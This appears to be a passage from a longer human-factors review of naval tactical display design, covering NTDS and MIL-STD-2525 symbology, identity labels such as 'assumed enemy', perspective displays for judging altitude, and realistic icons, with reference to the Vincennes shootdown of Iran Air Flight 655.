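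In the early 1960s, the U.S. Navy introduced the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), which gave its ships computer-drawn symbols for tracks. Other navies adopted the symbols, and *Evaluation of symbol sets for naval tactical displays* (McFadden, Jeon and colleagues, 2008) describes the version on Canadian frigates. The shape shows the affiliation: a circle is a friend, a diamond is hostile and a square is unknown. A ship is shown by the whole shape, an aircraft by the upper half only, and a submarine by the lower half only. A hostile aircraft therefore looks like a caret (^), and a hostile submarine looks like a V.

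This scheme produces nine symbols from three shapes, and early consoles could not have handled much more. According to ETHW's *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, a chapter in an online engineering history, the original concept placed artificial symbols on top of the raw radar picture. The symbols had to stand out from radar echoes of the same color. The console would show track number, course, speed and altitude only for a selected track.

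Short, straight lines also suited the hardware. The Navy training text *Data Display Group AN/UYA-4(V)* describes how a later console in the NTDS family drew symbols. The symbol generator read one stroke at a time from memory, moved the electron beam a space or two across a small grid, and paused for the beam to settle. Such a screen has to redraw every symbol many times a second to avoid flicker, so each extra stroke leaves less time for other tracks. A 30-stroke outline of an aircraft would take about five times as long to draw as a six-stroke shape.

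As displays improved, navies added color and invented variants for neutral tracks and other special cases, but they did this piecemeal and no version was standard across navies. In the early 1990s a NATO working group drafted a common set of symbols, STANAG 4420. NATO never ratified it, but the U.S. Department of Defense used many of its ideas in MIL-STD-2525, the American standard for military symbols. NATO's counterpart is APP-6. Edition A traces its symbols for air and sea tracks partly to NTDS and combines them with the symbols that armies draw on maps.

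### Frame, fill, icon and modifiers

Davidson and Wetzel (2007), in *Common Navy Warfighting Display Symbology Implementation Guide*, explain how U.S. ships should apply MIL-STD-2525. A symbol in this system has up to four parts:

- The **frame** is the outline. Its shape shows the affiliation and whether the object is in the air, on the surface or under water.
- The **fill** is the colored area inside the frame. Operators can turn it off, in which case the frame takes the color.
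- The **icon** is a small picture or letter code for the type of object, such as a helicopter or an aircraft carrier.
- **Modifiers** are text and marks around the frame, such as a track number, an altitude or a line for course and speed.

Red stands for hostile, blue for friend, yellow for unknown and green for neutral. Color repeats what the shape already shows, so operators can still tell the symbols apart if sunlight washes out the screen's colors, one color channel fails, or they are color-blind.

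The modifiers could show a track's altitude on the shared map, which the large screens on Vincennes could not do. Davidson and Wetzel suggest a text tag beside the symbol that gives the altitude in thousands of feet, so an officer could read it without hooking the track. But their tags don't include an arrow to show whether the aircraft is climbing or descending.

The table shows how the same three tracks would look in both systems, using edition B of MIL-STD-2525 with fill and icons turned on.

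| Track | NTDS | MIL-STD-2525B |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly fighter in flight | Upper half of a circle | Blue circle cut off at the bottom, with an aircraft icon |
| Unidentified ship | Whole square | Yellow shape with four lobes, like a clover |
| Hostile submarine | Lower half of a diamond | Red diamond cut off at the top, with a submarine icon |

The symbol for an unidentified ship could confuse crews who change systems. In NTDS a square means unknown, but in MIL-STD-2525 a green square means neutral. An operator with years of NTDS experience who sees the green square on a screen with poor color could read it as unknown. American tests in 1991 found little sign that NTDS experience confused operators who were learning NATO's draft symbols. But that draft still used a form of the square for unknown tracks, so the tests can't show whether MIL-STD-2525's clover for unknown and square for neutral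 cause confusion.

Both standards have changed since the experiments described below. Edition D of MIL-STD-2525, the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), replaced edition C of 2008. A standards catalogue lists edition E (Department of Defense, 2022) as the most current. NATO (2023) published edition E of APP-6 in October of that year.

### "Suspect" and "assumed friend"

Friend, hostile and unknown are too few categories for an operator who has some evidence about a track but not enough to identify it. Davidson and Wetzel give definitions from the U.S. data-link standard. A friend belongs to a declared friendly nation. An assumed friend is a track that the crew takes to be a friend because of its characteristics, behavior or origin. A suspect is potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality. An "unknown" is a track that someone has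 evaluated but failed to identify, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A track that nobody has evaluated yet is "pending".

One aircraft can satisfy two of these definitions. Iran Air Flight 655 was flying inside an airway and sending a civil IFF code, which would support "assumed friend". It had also taken off from a military airfield in Iran, and a suspicious origin is enough for "suspect". The definitions don't specify which evidence takes priority, so a crew needs a further rule.

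In the Navy's scheme, an airliner that the crew has recognized is either an assumed friend or unknown, depending on the identification rules in force for the operation, although "neutral" would seem to fit. Davidson and Wetzel recommend coloring airliners purple in both cases. They report that purple significantly improved operators' ability to tell commercial from military aircraft, but they give no figures. The color would not have helped Flight 655, because it appears only after someone has identified the aircraft as an airliner.

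The designers tried several ways to draw the intermediate grades. NATO's draft used a dashed outline, but American evaluators could not make the dashes clearly visible. Edition B of MIL-STD-2525 put a small question mark at the upper right of the frame. Edition C returned to dashes, but alternated white with the affiliation's color. The Navy's laboratory at Dahlgren, where Davidson worked, had proposed alternating dashes after its own tests.

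### The Canadian comparison

Canada's Halifax-class frigates used NTDS symbols, and the navy was considering MIL-STD-2525B for their modernization. McFadden and colleagues asked ten people to count a particular symbol, such as the one for a hostile aircraft, among 50 symbols scattered over a dark gray screen. Each screen had three to six target symbols. Everyone used both NTDS and MIL-STD-2525B symbols, each in a single color and in full color.

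Each person completed 324 runs of 12 scored trials over ten days. Most runs mixed the target with only one other kind of symbol, to find out which pairs people confused. The main comparison used 36 runs in which all nine symbols appeared together, as they might on a ship.

People were faster with NTDS than with MIL-STD-2525B when the symbols were in a single color, but the two systems did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy when the symbols were color-coded. The single-color MIL-STD-2525B symbols for friendly and hostile aircraft and submarines were hard to tell apart, because a circle and a diamond of the same size look alike once the top or bottom is missing. Color removed most of the confusion between friends and hostiles. If a console lost its color, its crew would therefore be worse off with the newer MIL-STD-2525B symbols than with NTDS.

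Color helped less in showing whether an object was in the air, on the surface or underwater. In both colored sets, people found ships more easily than aircraft or submarines, partly because the aircraft and submarine symbols differ mainly in whether the top or bottom is missing. This is a drawback for air defense, where aircraft are usually the most urgent tracks. NTDS partly compensates by drawing ships about twice as tall as aircraft and submarines, which makes a ship hard to mistake for either. MIL-STD-2525B keeps the symbols closer in size to leave room for icons.

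In edition B, a neutral aircraft and a neutral submarine are both green squares that differ only in whether the border is missing at the bottom or at the top. In pilot tests at the recommended size, people could hardly see the difference, so McFadden and colleagues left the neutral symbols out of the experiment. Davidson and Wetzel later recommended cutting a notch in the square when no icon is present, and reported that it helped.

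The result in color is only limited evidence that the two symbol sets work equally well. With only ten participants and a strict significance level of 1 percent, the test could have missed a modest difference. The researchers had also improved both sets beforehand, giving NTDS thicker lines and MIL-STD-2525B a thicker, unbroken outline, so the result applies to the frigates only if their consoles use the improved drawings. The participants were civilians, so the test did not measure how sailors with long NTDS experience would cope with the change.

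Further experiments with nine people used the colored MIL-STD-2525B symbols to test the effects of icons and map backgrounds. Neither significantly affected how quickly or accurately people counted aircraft, but icons slowed the counting of ships and submarines. Much of the difficulty with the underwater symbols probably arose because mines and decoys had no frame, so people had to look for three different shapes at once.

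The icons were harder to find than the frames. Counting one type of platform took 9 to 11 seconds on average. Icons with a distinctive color or outline, such as a white fishing trawler among black warships, were quickest to find. After training, people named at least 91 percent of every icon type correctly, but they were slow to name tankers, which carry the letter K. McFadden and colleagues recommended using only a few very distinct icons at a time. The icons in the study were simple pictograms and letters, and lifelike pictures of ships and aircraft raise further problems.

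### The Australian detection test

The Canadian experiments did not include suspects or assumed friends. *Detection of Common Warfighting Symbology (MIL-STD-2525) Air Symbols* (Fletcher, Arnold and Cockshell, 2011) tested both, because Australian naval projects had to use edition B of the standard. The researchers showed 23 employees of Australia's defense research organization a black screen with 10 or 40 aircraft symbols. In each of 800 trials, each person had to decide as quickly as possible whether a given affiliation was present. It was absent in half the trials. The researchers also varied whether the symbols contained icons and whether pairs of them overlapped by about half.

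Searching for an unknown or neutral symbol took about 12 milliseconds longer for each symbol added to the screen, a small enough increase that these symbols seem to pop out of the display. For friend, assumed friend, suspect and hostile symbols, the increase averaged about 25 milliseconds. With 30 extra symbols, the difference between the groups comes to about 0.4 seconds, which would rarely matter on a ship.

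The errors are more worrying, because people missed about 15 percent of the friend, assumed friend, suspect and hostile targets when symbols overlapped. Overlap affected unknown and neutral symbols much less. Icons slowed the search somewhat but did not increase errors. The Canadian study had found no significant effect of icons on counting aircraft, but its participants only had to separate the basic affiliations, while participants in the Australian study also had to notice a small question mark beside the frame.

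In edition B, which marked suspects and assumed friends with a question mark, people found a suspect more efficiently than a hostile and an assumed friend more efficiently than a friend. Fletcher and colleagues attributed this to a known feature of human vision, that people notice the presence of a mark more easily than its absence. An operator looking for hostiles, the aircraft he could engage, had to look for red symbols without a question mark.

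Edition C's dashed frames helped one pair of affiliations and harmed the other.

| Pair | Edition B | Edition C | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and suspect | Suspect has a question mark | Suspect has a red and white dashed frame | People found both more efficiently and missed fewer hostiles |
| Friend and assumed friend | Assumed friend has a question mark | Assumed friend has a cyan and white dashed frame | People found both less efficiently and missed more |

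The search time added by each symbol fell to about 10 milliseconds for hostiles and 15 for suspects. Participants complained that cyan and white looked too similar in the symbols for friends and assumed friends. Fletcher and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as the length of the dashes or the monitor.

The color values support what the participants said. The usual formula for contrast on computer screens gives a ratio of about 3.7 to 1 between white and the red in the test, but only about 1.25 to 1 between white and the cyan. Davidson and Wetzel had specified a darker blue for dashed frames without fill, which would have raised the contrast with white to about 2.7 to 1. The Australian result is therefore a good reason to avoid cyan-and-white dashes, but not to give up dashed frames for assumed friends.

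The task was simpler than work in a CIC. People searched still pictures for a few seconds and could not hook a track to check it. A real crew has longer to notice an error but must also deal with moving tracks, text tags and other duties. The test recorded missed targets but not what people mistook them for, so the confusion between paired symbols is an inference from the misses and the comments.

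### What an identity symbol hides

Even a clearly visible symbol leaves out most of what an operator needs to judge whether it is right. Suppose four aircraft have the same blue symbol, with identical frame, fill and icon. The first answered an encrypted IFF challenge ten seconds ago. The second reported its position by data link, but the link has since lost it. An officer marked the third as a friend an hour ago because it was flying where he expected a tanker. Another ship identified the fourth, for reasons nobody on this ship knows. The first identification is strong, but the others may be wrong.

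A symbol that says only friend, hostile or unknown doesn't show how certain the identity is, who or what assigned it, or when. The categories "assumed friend" and "suspect" give a rough idea of certainty, but they don't separate a nearly certain identity from a guess, and they don't show who or what assigned it or when.

Both Aegis shootdowns show why a symbol should indicate the quality of the evidence behind it. The "F-14" tag on Vincennes did not show how weak its evidence was, and the officer who saw a blue (friendly) track while Gettysburg was firing would have needed to know how recent and well founded that identification was.

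The modifiers have room for some of this. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2525B w/Change 2* includes a text field for a date and time beside units, equipment and installations. But the field isn't defined as the time when someone assigned the identity, so the time could refer to several things. The tags that Davidson and Wetzel suggest for ships include the track number, two IFF codes, the altitude and two lines of free text, but no source or age for the identity.

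Putting all of it beside every symbol would clutter the map. A console could instead show the details when an operator hooks the track, such as "Friend: Mode 5 reply, own ship, 10 seconds ago" or "Friend: entered by hand, 62 minutes ago". This would help only operators who had a reason to hook the track. A symbol that faded or changed its outline as the identity aged could give them a reason, but operators might miss that small difference too, as the Australian participants missed the dashes. Showing how reliable an identity is would be harder when software has assigned it, because the software's confidence estimate may be wrong.

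### Does "unknown, assumed enemy" steer later judgment?

The standing label for tracks from Iran in 1988 was "unknown assumed enemy". Critics can reasonably object that this label led the crew to presume a track was hostile from the start. Operators who see "enemy" on the screen may interpret later evidence to fit that label.

This is plausible given the Navy studies in which officers explained away cues that didn't fit. But those studies did not test the effect of this label, and participants in the Canadian and Australian experiments only searched for symbols and did not judge threats.

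The events of July 3 suggest that the label alone was not enough to convince a crew that an attack was coming. USS Sides was under the same instruction, and its captain still judged that Flight 655 was not a threat. Captain Rogers had watched other airliners use the airway, and any that had taken off from Iran should have had the same label. The report of an F-14 was far more specific and applied only to this aircraft, so it probably did more than the standing label to persuade the crew of Vincennes.

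The label may have influenced the decision more through procedure than through psychology. If Admiral Crowe was right that an assumed enemy called for the same treatment with or without the F-14 report, the label kept the crew warning the aircraft and preparing to fire until someone found a reason to stop, even if it did not change what anyone believed about the aircraft.

The label can also lead an officer to count the same fact twice. Every track from Iran was labeled an assumed enemy, so the label added no information beyond the place of origin. An officer who thought "it came from Bandar Abbas, and it's an assumed enemy" had only one reason for suspicion. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may also have counted the missing IFF reply twice.

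An experiment could separate the effect of a label's wording from the effect of the rules attached to it. Researchers would show comparable crews the same ambiguous aircraft, labeled "unknown" for some and "unknown, assumed enemy" for others. They would run the test once with identical rules for warning and firing, and once with rules that changed with the label. If crews who saw "assumed enemy" remembered the aircraft as more threatening or missed more signs that it was civil, even under identical rules, the wording would be at fault. If the groups differed only when the rules changed too, the difference would come from the rules.

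Navies have a good operational reason for a cautious default. During the Vietnam War, American carriers in the Gulf of Tonkin needed to pick out any hostile aircraft among heavy friendly traffic. According to ETHW's *The Naval Tactical Data System in Combat*, the task force tracked all known friendly and neutral aircraft, and could then assume that any other aircraft was hostile. Working by elimination saves time because the crew doesn't need proof that an aircraft is an enemy before watching it closely and warning it. Flight 655 was in the air for only about seven minutes. If it had been an attacker, a crew that waited for proof before taking precautions might have acted too late, and the attack on USS Stark a year earlier had shown that danger.

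Elimination works only if the list of friends and neutrals is complete. Flight 655 was behind schedule, and observers on Gettysburg thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. In both cases the crew's information was incomplete, so the aircraft fell into the group that might be hostile.

A ship could keep the same precautions but label an aircraft "unidentified, from Iran" instead of "assumed enemy." The new label would state the evidence without drawing a conclusion, and it would give the crew the same reason to watch the aircraft and warn it by radio. A separate rule could set the distance at which they must do so. None of these studies tested whether crews would judge ambiguous aircraft more accurately with that wording, but they would at least no longer be tempted to treat "assumed enemy" as a finding about the particular aircraft.

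## Do three-dimensional displays help operators judge altitude?

Three-dimensional displays made altitude easier to judge than the plan views of the 1980s and 1990s did, mostly because those plan views hid altitude until an operator hooked a track. When researchers drew altitude directly on a flat map, people found high, low, climbing and descending aircraft at least as quickly as they did in three dimensions. Three-dimensional displays help more with shapes, such as a mountain range that could hide a low-flying aircraft.

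### The Applied Physics Laboratory prototype

A plan view shows the airspace from directly above, so an aircraft at 2,000 feet and another at 30,000 can appear at the same point on the map. In the early 1990s the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a prototype perspective display for the Navy, intended for air-defense commanders. It drew the airspace in three dimensions on a flat screen, from an oblique viewpoint. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control* (Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, 1994) describes the prototype.

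The prototype drew the earth as a sphere with mountains, and commercial airways as transparent strips on its surface. Each aircraft was a small model, tilted to show whether it was climbing, descending or level. Its shadow was drawn directly below it, regardless of the sun's position, so the gap between aircraft and shadow indicated altitude. For a more exact reading, the user could switch on a ruled vertical line from the surface to the aircraft, though this added some clutter. The user could view the scene from any place, distance or angle.

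Dennehy and colleagues gave three main arguments for this design. First, officers would no longer have to hook tracks one at a time to learn their altitudes, or watch the numbers change to learn whether a track was climbing. Second, a picture that resembled the real world would take little effort to interpret. Third, an officer who cannot see an altitude may assume one that fits the situation, and then have trouble giving it up after learning the real figure. This last argument fits the Vincennes case well, since people there kept believing that the aircraft was descending when the instruments did not show a descent.

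The prototype's designers reported no test with operators. They cited a 1987 experiment by Ellis, McGreevy and Hitchcock, in which airline pilots had twice as much difficulty using altitude when it appeared as text on a plan view as when it was part of a perspective view. They acknowledged that this result did not apply directly to their prototype because the pilots used a different display.

### One screen point, many positions

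A flat screen has only two dimensions, so an aircraft shown at one point on it could be anywhere along a line of sight through the airspace. In a plan view that line is vertical, so only altitude is uncertain. In a perspective view the line slants, so the aircraft could be close and high or distant and low. Smallman, St. John and Cowen (2002), in *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control*, put the usual viewing angle of perspective displays at 25 to 45 degrees above the surface.

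The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a viewpoint so far away that the lines of sight are nearly parallel. If the viewing angle is θ, the aircraft's distance into the scene is *y* and its altitude is *z*, its height on the screen is

*s = y* sin θ + *z* cos θ.

At a viewing angle of 90 degrees, the display is a plan view, which shows distance at full scale but does not show altitude. At 30 degrees, distance into the scene shrinks to half its length and altitude to 87 percent, an effect called foreshortening. Distances from left to right do not shrink, so a mile across the screen appears twice as long as a mile into the scene.

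Suppose two aircraft are on the same bearing, and the display shows them from an angle of 30 degrees. All distances in the table are in nautical miles, and screen heights are measured on the display's left-to-right scale.

| | Aircraft A | Aircraft B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance into the scene | 30 | 35 |
| Altitude | 4.1 (25,000 feet) | 1.2 (7,500 feet) |
| Screen height due to distance | 15.0 | 17.5 |
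| Screen height due to altitude | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Total screen height | 18.6 | 18.6 |

The two symbols appear at the same spot, although one aircraft is 17,500 feet higher and five miles closer. A plan view would show them five miles apart but would not show which was higher.

A symbol's movement is ambiguous too, because when the viewpoint is behind the ship, an approaching aircraft moves down the screen even if it is climbing. In one minute, an aircraft with the speed and rate of climb of Iran Air Flight 655 comes 6.4 miles closer and gains about 1,600 feet. If the viewpoint is 30 degrees above the horizontal, the approach moves the symbol down by 3.2 miles on the screen's scale, and the climb moves it up by only 0.2. An operator who took the downward movement for a loss of altitude would make the same mistake as the crew of Vincennes, but here the display would contribute to it.

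Foreshortening also distorts headings. Seen from the south at 45 degrees, an aircraft flying level on a course of 045 seems to be on about 055. If it is also descending at 15 degrees, the apparent course is about 066. Smallman, Oonk and colleagues (2001), in *Searching for Tracks Imaged as Symbols or Realistic Icons*, asked people to find aircraft on a given heading in such a view. When the display showed small aircraft models with their heading lines drawn in perspective, more than 36 percent of the choices were wrong, compared with about 2 percent on the other displays. The participants knew about the distortion but still had trouble correcting for it.

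People could in principle learn to allow for foreshortening. In another experiment, described in a 2002 review by Smallman and colleagues, participants adjusted ten posts in a three-dimensional scene until each seemed as long as a reference post. Some posts ran across the scene, some into it and some upward, and the viewing angle ranged from 22.5 to 90 degrees. Participants corrected too little for the foreshortening of posts that ran into the scene and too much for that of upright posts. An air-defense operator who made the same errors would underestimate the distance of faraway aircraft and overestimate the altitude of high ones.

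### What drop lines and shadows add

A drop line is a vertical line from the aircraft to the surface below it. Its foot marks the aircraft's position on the map, and its length shows the altitude. In the example, the foot of A's line is 15.0 miles up the screen and the foot of B's is 17.5, so an operator can see which aircraft is closer. A's line is 3.6 miles long and B's is 1.1, so the operator can also see that A is higher. Without drop lines, the operator sees only the height of each symbol on the screen, which combines distance and altitude.

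True perspective complicates this slightly because things farther away look smaller, so two aircraft at the same altitude but at different distances have lines of different lengths. Marks along the line solve the problem because the operator can count them instead of judging length. The laboratory's prototype used a ruled line for this reason. McGreevy and Ellis (1991), in *Format and Basic Geometry of a Perspective Display of Air Traffic*, described a similar solution for a cockpit display, with lines down to the map and tick marks showing altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft.

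Cowen, Smallman and Schiller (2000), in *Track Location Enhancements for Perspective View Displays*, tested whether drop lines and drop shadows help people locate aircraft. Participants looked at the tracks and then marked their positions from memory by sticking pins into a blank paper map. They were significantly more accurate with either aid than with a perspective view that had neither. Because the pins recorded positions on the map, this part of the test is better evidence about location than about altitude.

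More lifelike graphics do not necessarily have the same effect. In the two laboratory studies in *Effect of computer graphics enhancements on spatial performance using perspective displays*, shading and computer-generated shadows did not improve judgments of direction or elevation. A drop shadow is useful because it marks the point directly below the object, which the shadows in these studies would not have done if they fell at a slant.

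The same studies found that people judged elevation better when they could rotate the scene, because aircraft that overlap from one angle can appear apart from another. The finding supports the laboratory's decision to let users move the viewpoint, but rotating the scene takes time and attention, much as hooking a track does. Rotation also suits a single-user console better than the large shared screens in a CIC. If the captain turned the view to check one aircraft, everyone else using that screen would have to find their own tracks again.

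### Why the early tests favored perspective

In 1988 Bemis, Leeds and Winer published a Navy experiment, *Operator Performance as a Function of Type of Display*, in which operators did better with a perspective display than with a conventional one at detecting threats and choosing aircraft to intercept them. Choosing an interceptor is demanding because the operator must compare the distance and altitude of several aircraft. On a conventional console he would have to read each altitude as text and remember it while he read the next. The result is a good reason to display altitude graphically, but it does not show that a perspective view is necessary.

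A 1997 experiment by Baumann, Blanksteen and Dennehy had the same weakness. People found descending aircraft faster on a perspective display like the laboratory's prototype than on a plan view with NTDS symbols. But the perspective display showed descent through the tilt of each aircraft, while users of the plan view had to hook a track and read a number in a separate window. The displays therefore differed in the form of the information and in whether it was visible without hooking, as well as in the view.

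Smallman and colleagues tested some of these differences separately in their 2001 search experiments. In the first, 32 students searched scenes of 48 tracks for six that matched a description, such as six descending aircraft. Each of four groups of eight saw either symbols or realistic icons, in either a plan or a perspective view. On all four displays, each aircraft had a post whose length showed high, medium or low altitude and whose arrowhead showed a climb or a descent. The groups did not differ significantly in how fast they found aircraft by altitude or by climb and descent. With only eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it did not support the idea that altitude is easier to find in a perspective view.

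The second experiment used 32 other students and eight displays. Each display was either a plan view with symbols or a perspective view with icons. Altitude and its trend appeared either as posts and arrows or as numbers, such as "9,000 ft" and "-25 ft/sec". This information either was always visible or appeared only when the user moved the cursor over an aircraft.

| Change to the display | Average time saved in finding six tracks |
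|---|---|
| Information always visible, instead of only under the cursor | 11.6 seconds |
| Plan view with symbols, instead of perspective with icons | 4.4 seconds |
| Posts and arrows, instead of numbers | 2.4 seconds |

These figures explain the 1997 result. If the effects simply add up, a perspective display with visible tilt would be 11.6 + 2.4 − 4.4 = 9.6 seconds faster than a plan view with hidden numbers, even though the perspective view with its icons was slower when everything else was equal.

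Icons could have caused part or all of the 4.4-second delay, because every plan view in the second experiment used symbols and every perspective view used icons. Smallman and colleagues had criticized the 1997 experiment for a similar flaw, changing several things at once. Their first experiment separated the effects of view and symbol type and found no significant difference for altitude. The safest conclusion is that perspective did not help, and that hiding the information did much more harm than choosing the wrong view.

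Hooking could hinder operators even more on an Aegis console than it did the students, who only had to move a cursor over a track to see its numbers beside it. But trained operators usually know which track worries them and may need to hook only that one, rather than search at random for six descending aircraft.

*Promoting Rapid Situation Awareness in Tactical Displays* measured how much people knew about the tracks over the course of a nine-minute air-defense scenario. Each of three groups of 13 used a different display: a perspective view with icons, a plan view with icons, or a plan view with symbols. Knowledge grew fastest with the perspective display, but it started at a third of the level for the plan view with symbols and took four minutes to catch up. In an encounter as short as the one with Flight 655, a crew would have had little time left to use what it had learned. As in the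 search experiments, the perspective display did better only on details that users of the plan view had to open a text box to see.

Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers in San Diego. Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues, working with the Navy's laboratory at Dahlgren, provide a partial check in *Building Situation Awareness*. They compared two sets of symbols on a plan view with realistic icons in a perspective view, and found no benefit from the three-dimensional display for estimating altitude.

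### Shapes and positions

A perspective view is better for some tasks. The San Diego researchers proposed that people understand the shape of an object or a landscape better in perspective, but judge the relative positions of separate things better in plan and side views. They first tested this with simple block shapes. Participants were faster and more accurate with the perspective view when they recognized the blocks or rotated them mentally, and with flat views when they used the same blocks to judge directions and distances between objects.

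The rule also held for landscapes. In *Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain* (St. John, Oonk and Cowen, 2000), people imagined standing at a marked point, looking in a given direction, and chose which of four pictures showed what they would see. They were faster with a perspective view. In related experiments with the same kind of terrain, people were also faster with a perspective view at judging whether a hill blocked the view between two places, but they were more accurate with a flat contour map, which encodes height explicitly, at judging which of two places was higher. Of these tasks, judging which place was higher is the closest to comparing the altitudes of two aircraft.

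Tracks are small, separate objects, and their positions usually matter more than their shapes. St. John and colleagues thought that shading and other depth cues could not overcome foreshortening for objects such as air traffic. A viewer can follow a mountain's slope from its peak to the ground, but an aircraft has no visible connection to the ground unless the designer draws a line between them.

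Air defense also has tasks that depend on understanding shape. A commander may want to know which valleys could hide a low-flying missile from the ship's radar, or where a gap in radar coverage lies among the hills. A perspective display should help with these questions before or between engagements, but it would be a poor way to check the altitude of one approaching aircraft.

Two further experiments showed that one job can contain both kinds of task. Participants had to place a chain of radio antennas across hilly country without exposing any to enemy positions. They did better with the flat map, probably because they spent most of their time on exact placement. When they only had to choose the most promising of three routes, they were much faster with the perspective view. The researchers concluded that people should get their bearings in a three-dimensional view and then switch to flat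 views for precise work.

### Altitude on a flat map

**Paired views** keep the plan view for position and add a side view for altitude. Cockpit display researchers, including Merwin and Wickens in *Evaluation of Perspective and Coplanar Cockpit Displays of Traffic Information* (1996), call this a coplanar display. The track profile in the TADMUS prototype was one such side view. In the example above, it would unambiguously show A at 30 miles and 25,000 feet and B at 35 miles and 7,500 feet.

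The profile view is also ambiguous, because it leaves out bearing. Aircraft 30 miles north and 30 miles south of the ship would appear at the same point if they were at the same altitude. The operator also has to find the same aircraft in both views, as the TADMUS crews did. In the antenna task, people did best, by a small margin, with a plan view and a perspective view side by side. Smallman and colleagues suspected that the effort of moving between the two views offset much of the benefit. Highlighting the hooked track in both views at once would at least remove the need to search for it.

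Altitude posts, like those in the search experiments, put a simple scale beside every symbol. An operator can pick out the lowest aircraft at a glance, without reading anything, but the posts are less useful for exact values. If a post grew by one pixel for every 500 feet, an aircraft at 40,000 feet would have an 80-pixel post. If the aircraft climbed at 1,600 feet a minute, its post would grow by only about three pixels in that minute, which nobody would notice.

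Numeric tags show altitude more exactly than three-dimensional displays, and an officer can compare them directly with a spoken report. The tags that Davidson and Wetzel suggested for Navy displays round altitude to the nearest thousand feet. If an aircraft climbs or descends at 1,600 feet a minute, its tag changes about every 37 seconds. An officer who looks twice within half a minute may see the same number both times and conclude that the aircraft is level. Tags in hundreds of feet would change about every four seconds, but they would take up more room, and the officer would still have to remember the earlier number.

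Trend arrows spare the operator from comparing altitude readings, since the computer does it. But the designer has to choose how much change is enough to draw an arrow. Suppose readings can be off by 300 feet either way. In ten seconds, an aircraft climbing at 1,600 feet a minute gains about 270 feet, which is less than the possible error in a single reading. In 30 seconds it gains 800 feet, a more convincing change. An arrow set to respond sooner will sometimes point the wrong way, while one set to wait will be late when an aircraft starts to dive. Software that combines many readings can reduce this conflict but not remove it.

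The arrow should also be based only on readings from the same instrument. For Flight 655, the transponder and radar altitudes differed by several hundred feet near the end of the flight. If a console switched from the higher source to the lower, comparing the two readings would show a false descent.

After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty and Crowe proposed an altitude figure and a climb-or-descent mark, which would have been a much smaller change than a new three-dimensional display. None of the experiments on perspective tested whether such aids lead an officer to reject a false report. Their participants only searched for tracks or remembered them, and did not have to choose between the screen and a confident colleague who contradicted it.

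### Stereo displays and headsets

Perspective on an ordinary screen lacks some of the depth cues of normal vision. A stereoscopic display shows each eye a slightly different picture, and a headset can also change the picture as the wearer's head moves. Both give the viewer information about how far away an object is. A volumetric display draws points of light in a physical volume of space.

Three-dimensional displays can help, but in laboratory tracking tasks a flat perspective picture with well-chosen viewing angles and reference lines could rival stereo. Smallman and colleagues objected in their 2002 review that even a display with every natural depth cue would only give people their everyday depth perception, which is not very accurate. Someone looking at a real aircraft in the sky cannot tell 10,000 feet from 12,000.

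There is little evidence on whether stereo displays or headsets help air-defense crews read altitude, and the benefit is likely to depend on the task. *Visuospatial task performance as a function of two- and three-dimensional display presentation* compared plan-view, perspective, stereo and volumetric displays. Qualified military and civilian air traffic controllers used them to judge altitudes and speeds, direct aircraft and avoid collisions. An altitude is a single number, which a plan view can print beside the symbol. To avoid a collision, a controller has to compare two paths in three dimensions at the same time, so a real impression of depth could help more.

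Any lifelike display of airspace also has a problem of scale, because the airspace over a fleet is wide and shallow. If a headset showed an area 100 nautical miles across as a model one meter wide, an aircraft at 30,000 feet would float only five centimeters above the surface. Climbing at 1,600 feet a minute, it would rise less than three millimeters in the model each minute. At Flight 655's speed, that climb would tilt the aircraft's nose up by about 2.4 degrees, too little for most people to notice.

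A designer can stretch the vertical scale to make such changes in altitude visible. With the scale stretched by a factor of five, the same climb would look like a slope of nearly 12 degrees, and the aircraft's symbol would rise 13 millimeters on the display in the minute. The operator could then see that the aircraft was climbing, but would need a number or a ruled line to know how high it was.

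## Do realistic icons work as well as operators expect?

In Navy-funded experiments, students identified ships and aircraft more accurately from standard military symbols than from small lifelike models. The models were better for a few tasks, such as finding aircraft on a given heading on a flat map. In other tests, flat silhouettes did better than older abstract symbols. Together, the results suggest that it matters more for pictures on a console to be easy to tell apart than to be lifelike.

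### Why people ask for realism

Smallman and St. John, who had both worked on the display experiments in San Diego, offered a theory in *Naive Realism* (2005) of why users and designers keep preferring highly realistic displays that perform poorly. They called this misplaced faith in realistic displays naive realism. In their account, people misunderstand their own eyesight and believe that they see natural scenes effortlessly, accurately and completely. If this were true, a display that copied the scene would give an operator a quick, accurate and complete picture.

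Each belief is wrong in a way that affects console work. The brain has to work out depth from an ambiguous image, and people misjudge distances even to objects in plain view and see only a small part of a scene sharply at any moment. A perfectly lifelike display would not remove these limits.

Researchers can test three parts of the theory separately: that people expect to do better with realistic displays, that they do worse with them, and that mistaken beliefs about vision cause the expectation. To test the first two, they would ask people which display they expect to do best with, then give them displays that contain the same information and differ only in realism. The theory would be wrong if people predicted their results correctly or did better with the realistic version. If people who understood the limits of vision asked for realism as often as those who didn't, mistaken beliefs would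 not explain the preference. People might want realism for other reasons, such as finding it easier to learn.

According to *Naïve Realism* (2011), a later article on the theory, many evaluations have found that more realism often makes performance worse. In the article's own experiments with terrain maps, participants generally expected more benefit from realism than they got. In the earlier San Diego experiments on icons, the researchers mainly measured performance, using times, errors and recall.

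### Naming one track at a time

In an experiment published in 2000, Smallman and colleagues showed people one symbol or icon at a time and asked them to name the type of ship or aircraft as quickly as they could. The symbols followed MIL-STD-2525B, and the icons were small three-dimensional models. People named the symbols faster and with fewer mistakes. Much of the advantage came from symbols that contain the first letter of the answer, such as F for fighter, because the letter prompts the word. People also did better with symbols without a letter than with icons, but the difference was much smaller.

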